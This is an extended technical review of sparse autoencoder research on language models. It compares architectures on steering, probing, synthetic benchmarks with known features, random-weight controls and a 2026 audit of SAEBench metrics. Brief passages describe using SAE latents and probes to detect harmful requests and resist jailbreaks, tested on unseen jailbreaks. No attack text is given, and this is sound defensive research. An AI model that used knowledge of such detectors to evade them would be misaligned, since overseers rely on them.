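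A better place on the frontier may not improve steering either. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0s at one layer, using them to make a model resist jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its safety training). Neither L0 nor the fraction of variance unexplained reliably predicted how well an SAE balanced safety against usefulness. Having latents for jailbreaks at that layer seemed to matter more. Very poor reconstruction would probably still hurt, but none of the 13 SAEs reconstructed that poorly.

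Apparent differences between architectures can also come from differences in training. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much intervening on latents for single tokens damages a model's predictions. In a comparison across different language models, TopK latents caused more damage than JumpReLU latents. When the model (Gemma-2-2B), layer, width and decoder constraints were held the same, JumpReLU latents caused more, though the effect was small (p = 0.036).

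Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes differed far more clearly. On a logarithmic scale, the median damage was 2.06 for the one from outside Google and 0.51 for the one from Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope keeps its decoder directions at length one, which would make each latent's effect smaller.

This problem will affect other cross-model work. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tests whether a latent's geometry predicts how easily it steers, uses JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma models and BatchTopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A difference between the Gemma results and the others could come from the SAE architecture or the language model.

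### Better labels for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the automated labels with tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They test how well each latent predicts each tag, using the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fires. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each of 11 forums, and choose a steering strength for each latent.

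On Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting did better than both, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler concepts than many Neuronpedia descriptions. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, so the comparison with LoRA probably favours the SAEs.

Removing the output-score filter made only a small difference, so most of the improvement came from choosing latents that detect a tag well. By contrast, better detection did not improve steering in AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and drop the rest. An SAE may steer well toward the concepts it represents cleanly and still do badly on a list of concepts chosen in advance.

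SAEs with low and high L0s steered about equally well. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability predicts steering best when L0 is low. Jørgensen and Hansen contrast the two results, but Wang and colleagues' finding does not imply that SAEs with a low L0 steer better.

Steering with one latent may also understate how well a large dictionary can steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are often not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the behaviour steer about equally well, and the paper suggests including related latents that feature splitting has separated. A wider dictionary splits concepts more, so a single-latent test could score it too low when a useful direction is spread over several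 latents.

### Probing under difficult conditions

For probing, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as telling whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

Their SAE probe works like SAEBench's sparse probing, but uses 16 or 128 latents and only the last token of each text. They compare it with five ordinary methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. An SAE loses some information, so they did not expect it to beat these methods with plenty of clean data. They hoped it would help when data are poor, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has less room to learn irrelevant patterns.

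To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, they simulate a practitioner choosing among probing methods. For each task, they select the ordinary method that does best on validation data and record its AUC on separate test data. They then repeat this with SAE probes included among the options. If SAEs are useful, the test AUC should rise. When the validation data cannot represent the test data, they compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

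| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse with SAE probes in the set |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
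| Shift | Eight test sets with changed language, names or style | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase.

A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

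A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's post about the study, objects that even a perfect SAE might lose this test. The model may not represent every concept at the chosen layer, and some concepts may combine too many features for 16 latents to capture. Ordinary probes can still combine many weak clues. On this view, the results are evidence against using SAEs as classifiers but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the model's features.

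### Whether newer architectures probe better

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE types, using SAEBench's SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The eight types were the benchmark's seven architectures, with the original and updated versions of ReLU counted separately. They averaged each SAE's test AUC over the tasks, kept the best-scoring L0 for each type, and looked for a trend by publication date.

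Probes with 16 latents did slightly better on newer architectures, but the trend was not statistically significant, and scores varied far more between tasks than between architectures. Results under the difficult conditions may also have improved slightly. With only eight data points, a trend has to be very strong to reach significance, so there could still be a small real improvement. A trend by date can also miss a difference between two particular architectures. The finding is consistent with SAEBench, where one-latent probing scores were close together.

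Kantamneni and Engels conclude in their post that lower reconstruction error at a given L0 does not seem to have improved probing. In the main experiments, a higher L0 helped, but dictionary width mattered little, even up to a million latents. Chanin notes that SAEBench has since added a probing measure based on this study.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, and tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected a probe that uses a few meaningful latents to generalise better than one that uses the whole activation.

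Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training set. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the missing information was absent from the SAE's output. Using Gemma Scope's reconstruction instead of the activation lowered a linear probe's AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. Testing only on familiar data can therefore miss most of the loss.

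The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They advise others to work less on the sparsity–fidelity frontier and more on known faults, and they cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example because of their progress on absorption. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's later work, which it judges by measurable tasks related to safety goals.

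Smith and colleagues also tested whether JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs depends on its very frequent latents. They changed the penalty to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens and trained SAEs with 131,000 latents. JumpReLU's reconstruction became slightly worse, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

They recommend weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent fires. Otherwise, an SAE could score well because it has thousands of latents for rare two-word phrases, even if a few uninterpretable latents that fire on most tokens do nearly all the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues' average counts every sampled latent equally, so it could have this problem. Such averages are also often about as high for SAEs trained on random models as for SAEs trained on real ones, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and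 Random Transformers* (2025) reports.

### Discovery instead of detection

In all of these probing and steering tests, the researcher starts with a concept and uses an SAE to detect or steer it. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified, such as an unsuspected source of bias in a model's answers. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which researchers can't produce until they know what concept to look for.

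The negative studies also contain examples of SAEs being useful. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests fired on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their final probes, so the SAEs had helped improve the training data for the ordinary probe that outperformed them.

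Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard test set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels checked were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. The researchers later found that inspecting an ordinary probe's mistakes could also reveal the bad labels. SAEs made the problem easier to notice, partly because Neuronpedia already has descriptions and examples for each latent.

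Architectures are hard to rank by how well they find concepts nobody has thought of, because there is no answer key for those concepts. Researchers can also easily misread what an SAE has found. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. Between 45% and 90% of these latents also fired when the researchers inserted a few associated words, such as "wait", into text without any reasoning. A language model wrote other counterexamples for the rest, and no latent met the researchers' criteria for a true reasoning feature.

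They suggest that sparsity itself favours such cues. Suppose a reasoning passage contains a cue word with strength 1 and content with the same total strength spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. With perpendicular directions and λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.25 from every strength, so the cue keeps 0.75 and nearly all of the content disappears. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, so dropping the L1 penalty would not necessarily solve the problem. In a small steering test, amplifying the supposed reasoning latents barely changed the model's benchmark results.

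## Tests where the right answer is known

Ma and colleagues showed that supposed reasoning latents fired on the wrong text, but they could not show which latents a perfect SAE would have had. Every comparison of architectures on a language model has this problem. Nobody has a list of the features that a model such as Gemma-2-2B represents, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE has found. If one architecture reconstructs better and another probes better, researchers cannot tell from the model which one's latents better match its features.

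Researchers have therefore looked for cases where they know the features, at least in part. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used language models trained on board games such as chess. Each position has known properties, such as a knight on F3, which researchers can compare with an SAE's latents. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. But a chess model may not represent the board in the terms a human would choose. Researchers can avoid this doubt by using artificial activations, whose features they create themselves.

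### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a standard test of this kind, *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

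The program generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy. A child feature turns off if its parent is off, at most one child of each parent stays on, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.
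4. It adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset.

With $c_i$ for the strengths, $d_i$ for the directions and *b* for the offset, the result is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i d_i + b$$

The hierarchy has 10,880 features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Base firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%. Each activation has 34 active features on average.

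The SAEs are trained only on the activations. They have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs on real models are also too narrow. This narrowness makes some feature hedging likely whatever the architecture.

### Scoring an SAE against the truth

The first score is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents and true features, with each latent paired to a different feature so that the average is as high as possible. A score of 1 means that every latent points exactly along its paired feature.

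The other score, F1, tests whether latents fire at the right times. For each latent and its best-matching feature, precision (*P*) is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall (*R*) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a "mammal" latent fires only on mentions of mammals but misses 40 of 100 mentions because of absorption. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. An SAE can therefore have good directions and still score poorly on F1.

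### Where the two orders part

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. For most of the SAEs, results varied too little between seeds to see on the charts, which is rarely true of tests on language models.

Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but did poorly on both truth scores. Matryoshka did best on both despite poor reconstruction, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other and in between. Choosing among these four by reconstruction would select the SAE with the worst latents. The four kept the same pattern in a variant with deeper trees, where ReLU did poorly throughout.

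Even Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974, so a linear classifier could extract the information from the activations.

The setup may favour Matryoshka because its smallest inner level had 128 latents, the same as the number of roots in the hierarchy. The deeper variant also had 128 roots, so it does not test whether this match matters. On a real model, researchers would not know which size to choose for that level.

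The order was stable when the researchers varied the correlations and firing rates. But when they made each feature's strength vary much more from one activation to the next, ReLU SAEs matched the true directions best. They could not explain this. If strengths in a real model vary that much, ReLU may not be the weakest architecture for finding directions, contrary to the usual view.

### Matching Pursuit and overlapping features

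A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time instead of using an encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this *k* times, each time fitting what is left. This is more flexible than a single matrix multiplication because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

To see what the flexibility does, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap worsened reconstruction for the other architectures but improved it for Matching Pursuit, even as Matching Pursuit's truth scores fell. It was apparently using accidental overlaps to fit the remainder with latents whose features were absent. Nobody could have seen this on a language model, where the overlap is fixed and the features are unknown.

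Flexible methods don't always fail this way. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the encoder, in this case with a procedure that solves for the best sparse strengths separately for each activation, and adds a penalty on similar directions that are active together. The method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. But the features in these settings fired independently, with no hierarchy, so the test was easier in that respect.

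### Disagreements between artificial tests

The SynthSAEBench paper did not include TopK, and other artificial tests have given conflicting results for it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery), although it explained about 67% of the variance.

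When some features occurred more often than others, TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference did not show up in reconstruction quality. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions. But TopK and BatchTopK are so similar that such a large gap between them could also come from a training failure.

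Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench. TopK came first and Matryoshka last at L0s of both 20 and 100, which lie on either side of the true value of 34. Matryoshka had come first in the original SynthSAEBench paper. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for this data and given Matryoshka a new way of reviving dead latents, so training choices can still affect the ranking when the right answer is known.

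Choi and colleagues varied the number of features, and gave the SAEs the same number of latents. This is the closest of these tests to asking whether a ranking survives a larger dictionary. The table shows TopK and ReLU SAEs on features that are equally common, with about 60 active at a time:

| Features and latents | Direction match, ReLU | Direction match, TopK | Variance explained, ReLU | Variance explained, TopK |
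|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 66% | 81% |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 63% | 65% |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 43% | 40% |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 27% | 40% |

ReLU and TopK recover directions equally well at the smallest size. At the larger sizes ReLU recovers them much better, though it reconstructs worse than TopK at three of the four. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.15 at the largest size, so TopK had learned almost nothing there, even though it explained 40% of the variance. The L0s do not match exactly (ReLU's was 87 at the largest size), but the mismatch is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one at 9,216, where ReLU's L0 was 62.5.

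TopK therefore recovers features best in one artificial world and worse than ReLU in another. Both tests used independent features with random directions.

### Too few active latents

SAEs also learn wrong latents when their L0 is below the true number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE then lowers its error by mixing features that occur together.

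A small example shows why. Let features A and B be perpendicular, each with strength 1 when present. Of 100 tokens, 20 have only A, 20 have only B, 40 have both and 20 have neither. The average number of active features is 1.2. The SAE has two latents, enough for both features, but may use only one per token. Compare a correct dictionary, with one latent for A and one for B, with a mixed one whose first latent points halfway between A and B:

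| Tokens | Error per token, correct | Error per token, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with only A | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 with only B | 0 | 0 |
| 40 with both | 1 | 0 |
| Total error | 40 | 10 |

The correct SAE must leave out one of the features whenever both are present. The mixed SAE reconstructs those tokens perfectly, and its error when A occurs alone is smaller than the correct SAE's error when both are present. Its error is a quarter of the correct SAE's, but it has no latent for A. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct dictionary would have no error.

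Training would move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there. Turning the first latent toward B by a small angle θ changes the total error to

$$20\sin^2\theta + 40(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

For small angles, the error added on tokens with only A grows with θ², while the error removed on tokens with both grows with θ. A turn of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, adds 0.2 to the error on the tokens with only A and removes about 8 on the tokens with both. The total error is lowest at about 38 degrees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs with any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs have more than *k* active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

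Unlike hedging in narrow dictionaries, this happens even when there are enough latents for every feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing with BatchTopK SAEs. On artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. When they trained one with an L0 of 5, all its latents were mixtures of features. Its error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE they built from the true features and limited to the same L0.

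When two features tended not to occur together, each latent acquired a negative component of the other feature. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. At an L0 of 18, latents also mixed features, but many remained correct.

### What this means for the frontier

At any L0 below the true value, an SAE with exactly the right features would reconstruct its inputs less accurately than a worse SAE with the same L0. A researcher comparing sparsity–fidelity curves in that range would therefore discard a training method that found the right features.

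How much this affects published rankings depends on the true L0 of real models, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. Mixing makes latents more similar, and in their artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes using 16 latents also performed best near that point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that the minimum can be broad, so the method is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the right one.

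Their estimated L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250. In SAEBench's tests on that layer, the frontier clearly separated most of the architectures only below an L0 of 100. If the estimate is right, the frontier separates architectures most clearly at L0s where better reconstruction is least likely to mean better latents. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 are also below 100.

L0 can also change which architecture looks better on a task. On that layer, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did about equally well on probing at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU benefits from having a separate threshold for each latent, because a single threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

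### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers don't know the right answer for real activations, but they can test a score on a deliberately wrong one, such as an SAE with random parts. If that SAE gets the same score as a trained SAE, the score is poor evidence that training found the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three such controls on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One has random latent directions that never change. Another lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point is at least 0.8. The third has a fixed random encoder, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 and about 74,000 latents:

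| SAE | Variance explained | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 79% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the SAE with directions near their random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the controls match trained SAEs. For their headline figures, they use the best control for each score, but no single control does well on every score. Across 30 comparisons covering different models, layers and architectures, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. Each comparison had only three seeds, so some of the gaps that were not significant may also be real.

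The RAVEL results also need a different baseline, because an edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. The SAE with fixed random directions scores close to 0.5. The trained SAEs also score close to it at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B (0.51 to 0.53), so those comparisons are not very informative.

The controls are also not fully random. Fixing the directions still lets the encoder learn when each latent should fire, which is what probing and automated interpretability measure. The limit of 0.8 also lets a direction move partway toward a true feature. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts true feature satisfies the limit (0.8² + 0.6² = 1) and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their latents are extremely unlikely to align closely with a given feature, but partial alignment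 may be enough for these tests.

They also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, the true feature's share can be at most about 0.31, and the scores fell to 69% for variance explained, 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for RAVEL. The probing and RAVEL scores are still fairly close to the trained SAE's, so the loose limit explains only part of the result.

The size of the gaps between scores matters more for ranking architectures than whether the controls "match" the trained SAEs. Trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs differed by 0.017 on probing and 0.002 on RAVEL. Replacing BatchTopK's directions with random ones lowered its probing score by only 0.029. A score that changes so little with random directions is unlikely to separate two good architectures. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the controls alongside any new architecture and comparing the gaps on each score. They present their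 findings as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* does this for Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32. Some of the randomised models had their weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input).

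SAEs on trained and random models often had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores. In a further control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Interpretability then fell to about the level of guessing, so the scoring procedure alone does not explain the similarity.

The gap in interpretability was larger on the smallest models than on the larger ones. The score may therefore become less informative as models grow. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models well, which fits this trend.

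A random network still gives the same token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. In the randomised 6.9-billion-parameter models, one latent fired on "small" and another on "tasks". These latents are easy to describe and correctly reflect what the random network contains. To distinguish trained from random models, the researchers measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased at later layers in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but stayed low in random models.

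The paper shows that an average interpretability score can't establish that SAEs learn anything from training, though it does not claim that they learn nothing. It tested only one architecture, so it leaves open whether another would find fewer single-word latents and score lower as a result.

### From artificial data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower bound because an architecture that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to work on a real model, where some features may not be fixed directions. A failure is therefore worth investigating, but the disagreement over TopK shows that it can depend on how the researchers generate the data and train the SAE. Success on the benchmark is even weaker evidence of how an architecture will perform on a real model, since real activations may have structure that the synthetic data lacks.

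Several patterns on the benchmark match those on language models, which counts in its favour. Matryoshka has better latents than its reconstruction suggests, JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly equal, and SAEs detect features less well than supervised probes. But researchers knew these patterns before they built the benchmark. A stronger test would be to predict a new ranking from artificial data and then check it on a language model.

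Chanin also used the benchmark to test the scores themselves, and showed that SCR rates worse autoencoders higher when many latents are deleted.

Choi and colleagues suggest agreement between random seeds as another link between artificial and real data. In their artificial tests, SAEs that learned similar directions from different seeds had usually found the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Researchers can measure this agreement on any language model without knowing its features. However, an SAE could learn the same wrong latents under every seed, because absorption and mixing both lower the training loss. Choi and colleagues' artificial features had neither the hierarchy that causes absorption nor built-in correlations.

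## The 2026 audit of the benchmark

Artificial data with known features can also show whether a benchmark gives better SAEs higher scores. In May 2026, Chanin used such data in an audit of six SAEBench measures: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, the original sparse probing test, and sae-probes, a later addition built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. Chanin also measured how much each score varies between evaluations of the same SAE and how it changes as an SAE trains. He concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, the two scores based on deleting latents.

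### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin measured reseed noise by evaluating the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed.

Suppose a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each on a score with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two results has variance σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is √2σ. If σ were known exactly, a difference would need to exceed 1.96 × √2σ, or about 2.77σ, to be significant at the 95% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate, *s*. The audit therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom:

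$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
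| TPP, 50 deletions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs is therefore five times the threshold on sae-probes but well below the threshold on the original probing test. TPP is even less able to distinguish SAEs. With 20 deletions, the number used in SAEBench's main tests, this SAE scored 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The threshold is about 0.063, so even an SAE that scored twice as high would not be reliably better.

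Repeating the evaluation helps. With *S* runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

which is 2.27*s* for three runs each and 1.46*s* for five. (The paper gives about 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which do not follow from its own formula.)

RAVEL's score is the average of a cause score and an isolation score, and it is much less noisy than either. The cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001. Independent errors would have given about 0.013, so the errors must nearly cancel, probably because an edit that changes the target fact more often also disturbs other facts more often.

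These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more and estimates that the standard deviation varies between SAEs by up to about twofold. The paper's tables show larger differences. For TPP with 50 deletions, the standard deviation was 0.003 on a Llama Scope SAE and 0.025 on a smaller Gemma Scope one. The thresholds also apply to one comparison at a time. Seven architectures make 21 pairs, so about one pair would exceed the threshold by chance even if all seven were equally good.

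### Scores that fall during training

Reseed noise doesn't show whether better SAEs score higher. To test this, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with L0s of 50 and 100 on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them throughout training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's average all improved.

For all four SAEs, TPP improved with 10 or fewer deletions but fell with 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four with 50 or more deletions, but with 10 it fell only for the two BatchTopK SAEs. The steeper of those two declines totaled about 0.09 over the run, roughly three times the threshold for a single evaluation.

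Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad measure, since it implies that training makes an SAE worse. But it could do so in some respects. In the Qwen3-8B results from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, absorption rose with more training data, and a concept with more absorption should be harder to delete. The SCR results with 10 deletions fit this explanation, because the score fell for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka, which limits absorption. The audit did not measure absorption, so the explanation is untested.

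*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a different reason to doubt TPP. Two SAEs can have nearly the same TPP score even when most of their latents differ. On Gemma-2-2B, TPP barely changed between SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, but only 2% of the latents from a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

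### Similar SAEs and different winners

The four SAEs in the training test differ a good deal, and their rankings on different measures were moderately similar, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 between pairs of measures. Chanin then compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of inner sizes drawn at random at each training step (one, two, three or four). For these SAEs, the average correlation was 0.08. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the original probing test had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs in a ranking, any single coefficient is imprecise, but the averages cover many pairs of measures.

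The audit includes three training runs of each Matryoshka variant, so it can divide the variation in a score into differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations of pure noise.

| Score | Variant | Training run | Checkpoint |
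|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, average | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Original probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's average. On the original one-latent probing test, retraining the same variant affected the score far more than changing the variant. Reseed thresholds leave out the variation from retraining, so a difference can exceed the threshold and still disappear when someone retrains the SAEs.

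On nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 deletions, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. On these scores, a researcher with one training run per variant would have picked a winner largely by luck. The count of nine is not separate evidence of a problem, as Chanin acknowledges. If winners were random, the probability of three different winners on a score would be (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%, so we would expect this on about 13 of the 34 scores.

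Another nine scores had the same winner every time, compared with about two expected by chance. But the winner was not the same for all nine. Using one inner size always won on reconstruction error, while using two always won on sae-probes with five latents.

### Agreement with known features

The strongest test of a score is whether it ranks SAEs by how well they match the true features. Chanin took 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, covering five architectures and seven L0s, and built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text or a real language model, so the test could not include them.

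The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and how closely the latents' directions match the true ones. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deletions for TPP and SCR.

| Score | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
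| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracks the true directions at every setting, but it does not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly all of these SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The TPP score with 10 deletions has no relation to the true directions. The correlation is stronger with more deletions, but it is stronger still (0.75 with 100 deletions) when the task uses rare features that the SAEs are too narrow to represent. A high TPP score may therefore reflect how the SAE mixes features together.

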